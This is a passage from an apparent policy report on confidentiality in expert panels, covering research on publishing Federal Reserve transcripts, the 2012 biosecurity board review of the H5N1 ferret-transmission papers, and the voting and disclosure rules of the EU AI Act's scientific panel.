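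Suppose, for illustration, that half of all members are able and always right, the rest are right 60 percent of the time, and outsiders never learn the right answer. If two members agree, outsiders should put the chance that each is able at 59 percent. If they disagree, the chance drops to 31 percent for each. Agreeing makes both look more able, so a member has a reason to give way even if she thinks she is right.

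Both effects should be strongest among newcomers. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that even in private, a young president with a career to make and a family to feed would oppose the governors more moderately.

Extra preparation should show mostly in the first part of a meeting, when members discuss the state of the economy, and conformity mostly in the second, when they discuss what to do about interest rates. Members spend weeks preparing their remarks on the economy, and Greenspan said little in that part. In the discussion of interest rates, he spoke first and the others had to respond to his proposal.

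### Turning transcripts into measurements

Hansen and colleagues counted the words, statements, questions and numbers in each member's remarks. To measure what members talked about, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It treats the chance that a particular word appears in someone's remarks as

P(word) = θ₁β₁ + θ₂β₂ + … + θ₄₀β₄₀

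Each *θ* is the share of the remarks that belongs to one of 40 topics, and each *β* is how common the word is within that topic. The program looks for the values that best fit the transcripts. No one specifies the topics in advance, but most are easy to recognize, such as inflation or trade. The shares then show how widely a member's remarks ranged across topics and how closely her mix of topics matched the committee's average.

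The researchers also examined which topics were associated with disagreement. They used a record from *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005), for which Meade read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted who objected aloud to Greenspan's proposals. From the topics that objectors tended to raise, the researchers could estimate how likely any member was to be dissenting at any meeting.

After November 1993, members on average spoke 30 percent more words in the policy discussion and cited 45 percent more numbers, while making 16 percent fewer statements and asking 29 percent fewer questions. This suggests that they were reading from scripts. But other things changed besides publication. President Clinton appointed more academic economists as governors, and the Fed began to edit its transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections. On February 4, 1994, the committee also issued its first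 public statement after a meeting (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*).

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with longer-serving ones, using the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η·Eᵢₜ + φ·(Tₜ × Eᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here *y* is a measure of how member *i* spoke at meeting *t*, *E* is her years of experience in the Federal Reserve system, and *T* is 0 before November 1993 and 1 afterward. *α* is the member's usual level, *δ* captures anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession, and *ε* is random variation. The main coefficient, *φ*, measures how much the effect of a year's experience changed with publication. It was about −0.21 for the count of numbers in the economic discussion. A newcomer's count therefore rose by about four per meeting relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. The average before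 publication was about eight.

### What newcomers did

The table gives the same comparison for the other measures. Each figure is the change for a newcomer relative to a colleague with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before publication.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | −6% (could be chance) | −34% |
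| Questions asked | −3% (could be chance) | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5% (could be chance) | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's average topics | −7% | +6% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more and brought new topics to the economic discussion. In the policy discussion, after Greenspan had stated his view, they said less, asked far fewer questions and kept closer to the topics others were discussing. Hansen and colleagues therefore found signs of both discipline and conformity.

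To judge whether the discipline effect or the conformity effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues borrowed the idea behind Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. A member counts as influential if other influential members later talk about the topics she raised. After publication, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Hansen and colleagues conclude that newcomers' remarks had become more informative overall, so the discipline effect outweighed the conformity effect.

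That conclusion needs some caution, because conformity could produce part of the measured influence. A newcomer who learns to talk about whatever Greenspan cares about will also seem to foreshadow what he says next time. Conformity less easily explains why newcomers' opening remarks on the economy also gained influence over the policy discussion that followed, since those remarks had become less like everyone else's. But that gain was small, between 2 and 7 percent for the committee as a whole, and Hansen and colleagues say the result does not show that interest-rate decisions improved.

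The researchers' check for earlier trends is also less reassuring than they suggest. They reran the comparison on meetings before the real change, as if publication had begun in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 47.5 percent relative to veterans, almost exactly as much as in 1993. Newcomers also made fewer statements and asked fewer questions in the policy discussion, with declines about half as large as those after the real change. None of these results was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the researchers attributed them to noise, but newcomers and veterans may already have been diverging. The evidence on dissent is fragile too. When the researchers used recorded objections instead of their topic-based estimate, newcomers did not change significantly more than veterans.

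### Fewer dissents, and who was dissenting

Earlier work had looked only for conformity. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage were the first to use the events of 1993 as a natural experiment. They studied 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and reported in 2008 that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan afterwards. Meade later corrected her 2005 article, which had overstated the rates of voiced disagreement, but she kept her conclusions.

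The political scientists Gardner and Woolley do not think this is conclusive. Members seldom disagreed with Greenspan before 1993, so disagreement had little room to fall, and it fell only slightly. Moderates also joined the committee in those years, and Greenspan may have worked harder to get agreement.

Gardner and Woolley's own study covers every transcript from 1978 to 2007. To measure how much members reasoned, they counted the sentences containing at least one word or phrase from a list of those people use when giving reasons. The share was 14.3 percent before publication and 18.6 percent after it, but the rise began almost exactly when Greenspan took over in August 1987, six years before anyone knew about the transcripts. Publication had no significant effect once they allowed for who was chairman, the state of the economy and how much members disagreed. Members used fewer contractions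 such as "I'm" and "don't" for a while, then mostly went back to their old habits.

Gardner and Woolley's results conflict less with those of Hansen and colleagues than they appear to. A member who reads out a careful script will use plenty of reasoning words, so the count of those words can hold steady while discussion becomes stiffer. Gardner and Woolley also average over all members, while Hansen and colleagues found the largest changes among newcomers. But the timing of the rise is strong evidence that a chairman can affect a discussion more than a publication rule does.

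Formal votes changed more dramatically. Thornton and Wheelock (2014), in *Making sense of dissents*, compiled every dissenting vote since 1936. From 1957 to 2013, presidents dissented 241 times and governors 208 times. But Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020), in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, point out that from 1994 to 2013 presidents dissented 72 times and governors only four times.

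Calomiris and Mamaysky believe that governors now settle their differences before the meeting. The governors could do so because they work in the same buildings. Laurence Meyer, a governor in the 1990s, recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. If publication pushed disagreement into those conversations, a transcript would be a full record of a less important meeting. Calomiris and Mamaysky also cite a 2015 study by Cannon, who found that governors cut back their comments after 1993 much more than presidents did. The tone of presidents' remarks continued to predict the economy, while the link between governors' tone and the economy reversed.

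The public could see dissenting votes long before 1993, so publishing transcripts did not make dissenting riskier. Publication arguably did make it riskier to object in the meeting and then vote yes, since readers would eventually see the contradiction. Governors could avoid that by objecting less or by dissenting more, and they dissented less. Greenspan's growing authority explains the decline in dissents at least as well. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* reports that under Greenspan, a member's decision to dissent also depended on the alphabetical voting order and on how many others had already dissented.

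The next few years may help distinguish these explanations. In January 2026, MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026) forecast that the long period of near-unanimity would end, depending on whom President Trump chose as chair and how politicized interest-rate decisions became. A governor quoted in William Blair's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026* told critics to expect the least groupthink in a long time. If governors dissent often while the Fed still publishes its transcripts, publication cannot have been the main reason they rarely dissented before.

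### Hiding a bias

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) provides the newest estimates, based on 5,570 recommendations that 102 members made at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Members' stated preferences differed from the final decision 22 percent of the time, but only 7 percent of formal votes were dissents, so most disagreement appears only in the transcripts. After publication, governors' rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points from 29 percent, and presidents' rate fell by about 4 points.

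The researchers then built a model of why members say what they say. In the model, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for higher rates, or in a recession, which calls for lower ones. Some members are experts who always know which it is. Any other member recommends higher rates only if

P(boom) ≥ π + Δ·R

*P(boom)* is how likely a member thinks a boom is, given the evidence she has seen. *π* is how sure of a boom she needs to be to recommend higher rates, which is low for someone who worries mostly about inflation. *R* is how much more expert she would look if she recommended lower rates instead, and *Δ* is how much she cares about looking expert. A member who always asks for higher rates gives outsiders no reason to think she is an expert, but if she occasionally asks for lower rates, she appears to follow the evidence. *R* is therefore large for her, and publication pushes her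 toward the middle because it lets outsiders see her recommendation.

Iaryczower and colleagues call this mimicking and estimate that it outweighs the harm from conformity. Publication made members worse at recognizing booms but better at recognizing recessions, and raised the overall probability of a correct recommendation. Governors cared more about their reputations than presidents did, which fits the larger fall in governors' disagreement. Newcomers also cared more than veterans.

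Like Hansen and colleagues, they conclude that publication did more good than harm, but for a different reason. Their model leaves out effort because they think that members with large research staffs are well prepared anyway. The two studies are not independent evidence, since both rely on the same event in the same committee. The correct interest rates since 1970 are also unknown. They estimate whether the economy was in a boom or a recession from staff forecasts and members' own recommendations, so their method cannot detect an error that nearly everyone made.

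Once Reserve Bank presidents knew that the public would read their remarks, their recommendations also depended more on unemployment in their own regions. In the researchers' simulations, differences between regions made recommendations less accurate when meetings were public but had no effect on accuracy when meetings were secret. Publication may have made members hide their general biases while encouraging them to speak for their own regions, which should concern anyone who appoints members to represent particular groups.

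### An experiment with a known right answer

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the right answer in advance and see how often a committee finds it. Fehrler and Hughes (2016) did this in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, with 132 students in Zurich who played 20 rounds in groups of two voters and one observer.

In each round the computer picked a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability, and the voters had to decide which it was. A quarter of the voters, on average, were well informed and saw the true color. The others saw one ball from a jar in which 11 of the 20 balls matched the jar's color, so their information was right only 55 percent of the time. The voters told each other what color they had seen, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it, which made blue the status quo. The observer then learned the true color and estimated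 how likely each voter was to be well informed, and the voters earned more money the higher that estimate was. A correct decision earned them more only if it raised that estimate.

If the voters share everything they know, they should choose the wrong color only when both are poorly informed, which happens in 56 percent of groups (0.75 × 0.75). Such pairs are wrong 45 percent of the time, so a secret committee should be wrong in about 25 percent of rounds.

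If the observer can read the chat and see the votes, a voter who changes her mind reveals that she is poorly informed, because a well-informed voter would never need to. A poorly informed voter should therefore stick to the color she saw. Each voter is then right with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55, or about 0.66. When the jar is red, the group is right only if both voters are, so it should be wrong 56 percent of the time. When the jar is blue, the group is wrong only if both voters are, which happens 11 percent of the time.

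The students came close to these predictions, except in groups where the observer could see the votes but not the discussion. Fehrler and Hughes had expected those groups to do as well as the secret ones.

| What the observer could see | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
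| The discussion, each vote and the decision | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Openness changed the kind of mistake groups made much more clearly than it changed the number. The six-point gap between the top and bottom rows is small compared with the uncertainty in the two figures, whose standard errors are 3.1 and 3.5 points. But open groups were about twice as likely as secret ones to stay with blue when they should have switched to red, and about half as likely to switch wrongly. Someone who fears a mistaken change more than a mistaken refusal to change might reasonably prefer open groups.

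The chat logs show how this happened. In secret groups, 92 percent of voters told their partner whether they were well informed, and almost nobody lied. When the observer could read the chat, only half told their partner. Four-fifths of those claimed to be well informed, and half of those claims were false. As a result, a poorly informed voter whose partner claimed to know that she was wrong changed her vote only about half the time, while in the secret groups she always did. When the observer could see only the votes, 19 percent of the well-informed voters misled their partners about the color, perhaps to look good by comparison.

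These results cannot be weighed directly against the discipline effect, because the students each received a ball and had no way to prepare by finding out more. The experiment isolates the effect Greenspan feared and leaves out the main benefit that Hansen and colleagues found.

### What carries over to risk panels

The Fed's five-year delay in publishing transcripts is its largest difference from most risk panels. FDA transcripts appear within 90 days, and SAGE's minutes usually came out within weeks once publication had become routine. After five years, a Fed member has little left to protect except her reputation, whereas a drug adviser faces patients and journalists on the day of the meeting. Such quick publicity probably has stronger effects on candor than any that researchers measured at the Fed. Gardner and Woolley consider five years enough to protect the committee's discussions,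 but nobody knows how much shorter the delay could safely be. In October 2026, Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, called for the Fed to release its transcripts sooner for the sake of accountability (Koroes, 2026, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*).

FOMC members also have salaries and research staff, so they can respond to scrutiny by preparing more. Outside experts who read the papers in the evenings have less room to do that and can instead decline to serve, as some British scientists said they might. Fed members also meet the same colleagues eight times a year, and most of the influence that newcomers gained over Greenspan appeared from one meeting to the next. The FDA's temporary members have little chance to build such influence. Being newcomers every time should make them more sensitive to publicity, but their careers depend mostly on other work,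 which should make them less sensitive.

Risk panels could more easily borrow the Bank of England's approach. Its rate-setters had come to spend the first day of each meeting debating freely and the second reading prepared statements. After a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years and none of the first. Hansen and colleagues favor this arrangement because publication encourages members to prepare but discourages debate. A risk panel could similarly publish each member's written assessment under her name and keep the discussion unattributed. Outsiders would then not see why anyone changed her mind, and members might save their real objections for the private session.

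The Fed's experience offers no guidance on handling dangerous information. Its staff black out a few passages, for instance to keep some market participants' identities confidential, and almost nothing else in a transcript could hurt anyone by the time it is published five years later. A discussion of how to make a virus spread more easily might be just as dangerous after five years, or more dangerous if the necessary equipment had become cheaper.

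## The US biosecurity board and the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011 a US advisory body had to judge two scientific papers that might have helped someone start a pandemic. It could not show the public its evidence without creating the danger it was assessing.

### The board and the two papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, provides its staff. According to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board first met in June 2005 and can have up to 25 voting members, from fields such as virology, law enforcement, intelligence and scientific publishing. Officials from the defense department, the state department and other agencies also sit on the board but do not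 vote. The board meets in public unless the health secretary closes a meeting under the same law that covers the FDA's committees.

Much of the board's work concerns dual-use research, which produces knowledge that people could use for good or harm. The bird flu virus H5N1 often kills people who catch it but rarely spreads between people. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had separately altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. NIH had funded both projects. In October 2011 the two teams had papers under consideration at *Science* and *Nature*.

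Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. The board considered the finding very important to public health because it meant the virus could one day cause a pandemic. But the papers also explained how the teams had adapted the virus, and the board feared that someone could follow the same steps to cause harm.

### Publishing the result without the methods

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main finding but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to impose this. It advised the government to ask the journals, which could have refused.

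In Bostrom's terms, this kind of editing works against a data hazard but not an idea hazard. Here the idea was public as soon as the board announced its advice, because people then knew that two laboratories had succeeded in the experiment. The board later acknowledged that both teams had used well-known techniques, so a skilled laboratory that knew the experiment was possible might have worked out the rest. Leaving out the methods could still have delayed such a laboratory and stopped a less skilled one, but nobody has a good way to measure how long the delay would have been.

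The compromise also created a problem, because health officials watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses might need the details that the journals were to omit. Someone would have to send those details only to the right people. In January 2012, Amy Patterson, the NIH official whose office ran the board, was discussing how to build such a system, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Official Discusses Reaction To Bird Flu Studies* (2012).

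### Why restricted sharing failed

The system for restricted sharing was never set up, largely because of legal obstacles. In its later report, *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), NSABB wrote only that restricted sharing raised complex questions, many of them legal.

US export regulations limit what technical information about certain dangerous microbes can be sent abroad. They exempt research that scientists publish openly, which is why a biologist can normally email a colleague in another country without asking permission. Once the researchers withheld their methods from publication and sent them only to a chosen list, that exemption would no longer clearly apply, and foreign readers might need licenses. The methods were meant mainly for those foreign readers, because H5N1 was circulating in birds in other parts of the world and the laboratories there would be the first to see it change.

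The Freedom of Information Act, however, would have let anyone request the full papers if a US agency kept them for distribution, and the agency would have needed an exemption to refuse. The Act has exemptions for classified information and trade secrets, but none written for dangerous unclassified science. The government could in theory have classified the methods, but then the foreign researchers who needed them could not have read them. It is also hard to see how Washington could have classified work that a Dutch laboratory had already done.

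Together, these two bodies of law made it hard to share the methods with the right people while keeping them from the wrong ones. Even without these laws, someone would have had to decide who counted as a legitimate reader, and each additional reader would have increased the risk of a leak.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva on the two papers. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. The participants concluded that a system for restricted sharing could not be set up quickly enough for these papers, and favored publishing them in full after a delay. Anthony Fauci, who represented the United States, told reporters that the view was "not unanimous, but a very strong consensus". The blog emptywheel, which regarded the security worries as hysteria, quoted him scornfully.

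### The closed meeting of March 2012

Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers, and the government called the board back for a closed session on March 29 and 30. The members read the new versions, questioned the authors, and heard from flu experts, journal editors, security specialists and health officials from several countries. They also received unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and a classified briefing. The briefing came from the intelligence agencies, according to KFF Health News' *National Biosecurity Panel To Hold Closed-Door Meeting On Bird Flu Research* (2012).

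The board started from a strong presumption in favor of publication. It would recommend restricting research only if someone could directly misuse the information to create a serious danger soon, or if the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. Applying that test, the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

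The board's report gives the arguments of both sides on Fouchier's paper, though not the names of the members who made them:

| Question | The 12 in favor | The 6 against |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | No. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes. The viruses appeared to be both |
| Would publication help public health? | Yes, by improving the monitoring of wild viruses and planning for vaccines | Probably not soon. Wild viruses may change in other ways, and monitoring is too slow to catch a new strain before it spreads |
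| Would secrecy harm cooperation? | Yes. Other countries might think the United States was keeping useful findings from them | Cooperation is essential, but that does not settle the matter |

The disagreement in the first row is about a fact. Eighteen people had read the same paper, and six thought it described a virus that the other twelve thought it did not. The majority's reading mattered to their vote, because they added that Fouchier should not include any further information that would allow someone to make a virus with both properties. If the six were right about what the paper already contained, it failed the majority's own test.

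Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive research with people who had a legitimate need for it. The board expected that findings too dangerous to publish would "likely emerge in the very near future". So although it recommended publishing these papers in full, it warned that full publication would not be suitable for the next ones.

### Osterholm's complaint

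One of the six was Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota. On April 12 he wrote to Patterson, copying the rest of the board, to object to how NIH had run the meeting. *Science* obtained the letter and published it the next day. Avian Flu Diary (2012) reposted the magazine's story, in which Osterholm charges that the meeting was "designed to produce the outcome that occurred".

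He did not say that anyone had lied to the board. His complaint was about the agenda and the choice of speakers, both of which he attributed to an NIH office, and which he thought had led to a one-sided weighing of risks and benefits. Some of the experts who addressed the board, he suggested, had an interest in the result. He had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, as CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* reported, so he was not against publishing this kind of research in general. (CIDRAP is the research center that Osterholm directs, and its news service covered the dispute closely.)

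Patterson replied on April 25. She denied that her staff had planned the agenda to reach a predetermined outcome, and answered Osterholm's points one by one. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that she attributed some of his claims to misunderstandings and noted that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

That last point is fair, but a member can't tell from a list of names and times what the speakers will argue, so Osterholm could have noticed the imbalance only when he heard them. He also had a structural argument that didn't depend on anyone's motives. NIH had paid for both studies, its staff arranged the meeting where they would be judged, and its director would receive the advice. A restriction on the papers would have been awkward for the agency whichever way its staff leaned.

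The board also had good reasons to change its mind, because the authors had given it new information about how dangerous their viruses were. If the agenda was designed to win over the members, it failed with a third of them. But the vote on Fouchier's paper would have been tied if three members had switched sides, so the choice of speakers could have affected the result by swaying only a few people. Nobody outside the room could tell which explanation was right, because the speakers had made their case in private.

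### What outsiders could check

The public learned the board's verdict on March 30, with little explanation. A short statement from the board mentioned new evidence that the findings could help with monitoring the virus, but CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* noted that the board did not elaborate. The full report, with the arguments of both sides, came out in mid-April, after Osterholm's letter leaked. On April 19 Francis Collins, the director of NIH, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the advice. Outside scientists therefore had about a week at most to respond to the board's reasons before the government acted on them.

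The report was quite informative for a closed meeting. It gave the vote and set out the minority's case at some length, which SAGE's minutes generally did not do. Readers could see exactly where the members disagreed, but those who had not seen Fouchier's paper could not judge who was right. The report also omitted the dispute over the agenda, which became public only because someone leaked the letter.

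The classified briefing was even harder to assess. The report mentions it only in the board's instructions, and none of the reasons on either side refers to it, so readers cannot tell whether the intelligence agencies reassured the members, alarmed them or told them nothing useful. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins wrote that the board had taken "relevant security information" into account, but did not say what difference it made.

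The board could have shown whether the briefing mattered, without disclosing its contents, by holding a trial vote before it and another afterwards and publishing both counts. Even this would have revealed something, since a large shift toward publication would suggest that the agencies knew of nobody trying to make such a weapon. A less revealing option would have been to let a few security-cleared people from outside NIH read the briefing and the agenda and report whether the board had heard a balanced account.

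Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2012 and Fouchier's in *Science* in June, after the Dutch government had required him to get an export license. Any flu expert could then read Fouchier's paper and judge whether the majority had described it correctly, but nobody could withdraw it. If the board had voted against publication, the government could have reversed the decision later, but outsiders could not have found out that it was mistaken. Panels that deal with dangerous information will usually face this trade-off. When a panel recommends secrecy, how it chooses its speakers deserves closer scrutiny, because outsiders will not see the evidence that could show it was wrong.

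The official record of the episode has also become less complete. NIH's web page on the board lists its meetings from 2005 to 2024 but omits the one in March 2012, and the page's list of reports omits the 2012 findings. By contrast, the board's published minutes of an open meeting in February 2022 name the speakers (NSABB, 2022).

### Review of hazardous biology in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 the board urged the government to catch dangerous research early, because by the time a paper is ready for a journal the knowledge already exists. US policy has since moved a long way in that direction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding what the order calls dangerous gain-of-function research, experiments that make a microbe more harmful. NIH then told researchers to check their own projects for such work. It paused about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis,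 according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the rules that followed.

Those rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that carries a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or infect new species, if the result could seriously harm society, including as an information hazard. The policy would probably have barred federal funding for both bird flu projects, but the researchers could have looked for money elsewhere.

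The policy directs researchers to plan how they will manage sensitive information and encourages journals to apply stricter review to papers that contain it, but it leaves publication decisions to the researchers and journals. It does not create the system for restricted sharing that the board called for in 2012.

If it is unclear whether a proposal falls under the ban, it goes to a new "independent third-party review body". Agencies had until October 18, 2026, to set it up. It will include both government officials and outside experts, so it is less independent than its name suggests. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies may give it information. It should normally reach a recommendation within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that their work carries no such risk.

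The rules on openness are brief. The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that could compromise national security, laboratory safety or business secrets. It must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify whether the public will see the names. The policy also does not require the body to disclose votes, reasons or dissenting views. The old board disclosed all three in 2012, though without naming the voters. Scientists may therefore have little information about why the body turned down a particular kind of experiment.

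This could matter because the definitions are broad. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes its purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. Published reasons would help show which of them is right and where the limits are for researchers. They could also reveal to a hostile reader which experiments the reviewers thought most likely to work, so the body would have to write some of its reasons in general terms, as the board did with the bird flu papers.

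The biosecurity board has not listed a meeting since November 2024, though it was not among the advisory committees that the health department closed in 2025. The department closed 75 of its 273 committees that year, including NIH's panel on new biotechnologies, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*. In September 2026 NIH's page for the board listed five voting members out of a possible 25, and 11 government officials who do not vote. Three members would be enough for a quorum. The charter on the page dates from April 2024 and was to expire after two years unless the department renewed it.

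The new policy gives the board no role. The board's most recent assignment was to advise on computer tools, including AI models, that could help someone design a dangerous microbe. The assignment supported a 2024 policy that the July 2026 rules have replaced. The White House science office is now responsible for bringing together officials from different agencies to follow that subject.

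## The EU's scientific panel on AI

The US biosecurity board had no settled way to handle findings it could not make public. The European Union wrote the rules for its scientific panel on AI before the panel first met, so readers can work out in advance who will see a company's documents and how much outsiders will learn.

The panel was set up under Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, through its AI Office. The panel advises the AI Office and can send it a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a particular model.

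According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel may alert the Commission when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. Makers of models in that category have extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but it can lead the Commission to demand documents, test the model or ask for changes. Since August 2, the Commission has also been able to restrict access to a model and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

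### Sixty experts and their countries

The European Commission appointed 60 experts on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes them as having experience in fields from frontier AI to technical auditing. Most work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium the vice-chair.

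The European Commission's detailed rules for the panel, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), cap its membership at 60. Each EU country should have one to three members if it has suitable applicants, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, writes that national governments, which had to approve the regulation, pressed for these quotas. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on such a new subject. In the end, all 27 EU countries got at least one seat, and 49 of the 60 members come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

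During their terms, members may not work for an AI company or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence. Zenner points out that the best researchers often have some tie to industry, such as a research grant or a contract to test a model for weaknesses. He thinks a panel can accept such ties if enough of its members have none.

### What the public is entitled to see

Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish the members' names, CVs and declarations of interest "without undue delay". The secretariat must also publish the panel's rules of procedure, its opinions and recommendations, and the participants and conclusions of any hearing the panel holds with outsiders. The Commission named all the members when it announced the panel, whereas the scientists on SAGE had been meeting for more than three months before the British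 government named them.

The secretariat may withhold an opinion if publishing it would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation does not define "strategic interests", and an official could stretch the term to cover an opinion that was awkward for trade talks. Unlike US law on National Academy reports, the regulation does not require an abridged version of a withheld opinion, although the exception could be read as covering only the protected passages.

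None of the exceptions covers dangerous information. If an opinion described how a model had helped testers design a pathogen, the secretariat could withhold the details only by treating them as a strategic interest or by relying on the secrecy rules that bind members individually.

Under Article 13 of the regulation governing the panel, members sign a declaration of confidentiality and may not reveal confidential information they acquire through the panel's work. They must also follow the EU's rules on classified and sensitive documents, and the Commission can dismiss a member who breaks any of these obligations. The regulation does not specify whether a colleague's argument or vote counts as confidential, but a cautious member would probably assume that it does.

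Members can still give their own opinions about AI in public. Panel member Maarten Herbosch thought the Act covered an incident at OpenAI that summer, but on October 19 he argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) that AI companies might not have to report similar incidents in future. The panel had discussed incidents of this kind ten days earlier. So the public may learn what individual members think about a subject without learning what they told the AI Office about it.

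Article 12 of the Commission's final text requires the secretariat to publish only the participants and conclusions, not agendas, minutes or votes, and sets no deadline. While the regulation was still a draft, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that the agenda and minutes of each hearing be published within two weeks, following the practice of the EU's board for digital services.

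### How the panel votes

An alert needs the support of "at least a simple majority of the members", which on a panel of 60 means 31 votes. The draft had set a higher threshold. The Future of Life Institute objected that this could prevent useful warnings, since an alert does not automatically have consequences for the company. The Commission lowered the threshold to a simple majority, and said it still required a majority because an alert could affect the company concerned.

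Because the rule counts all members, including those who do not vote, failing to reply has the same effect as voting no. If 25 members supported an alert, 10 opposed it and 25 did not reply, the alert would fail.

The panel's rules of procedure could change that result. Article 8 requires them to cover voting, "including through silence procedure". Under a silence procedure, the chair or secretariat circulates a proposal and treats anyone who does not object by a deadline as agreeing. In the example above, 50 members would count as supporters. In the strictest form, a single objection stops the proposal. It is unclear whether the panel could use a silence procedure for alerts, because Article 18 requires a decision by a majority of members, and silence may not amount to a decision.

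A silence procedure suits a busy panel whose members live in many countries, and it does little harm in routine business. But it is a poor way to find out what experts think about a disputed risk, because a member with doubts has to raise them alone and in front of everyone, while members who have not read the proposal count as agreeing with it. It also produces no vote count. Simultaneous voting, as used at the FDA, makes every member take a position.

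Unlike the FDA's advisers and the European Medicines Agency's committee members, the AI panel's members have no right under the regulation to record a dissent. The panel could add this right to its rules of procedure, but only if the secretariat agrees, because Article 8 requires the panel and its secretariat to decide the rules jointly.

The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the panel's secretariat. Unless the panel votes by secret ballot, the AI Office's staff will therefore probably know how each member voted. The Commission also decides whether to renew members' terms and who gets the panel's paid assignments. Members could face the disadvantages of both open and secret voting, since the institution that appoints them would see their votes and the public would not.

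### Sixty voters and three readers

The best evidence about a model's risks often belongs to the company that built it. Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's regulation allow the panel to ask for such evidence, in these steps:

1. The Commission appoints a member as rapporteur, who leads work on a task, and usually two others as contributors.
2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, authorizes the rapporteur to ask for the documents.
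3. The rapporteur explains why the task is impossible without them and why the request is no broader than necessary.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is justified, weighing the company's trade secrets. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
5. If it agrees, the Commission requests the documents from the company.
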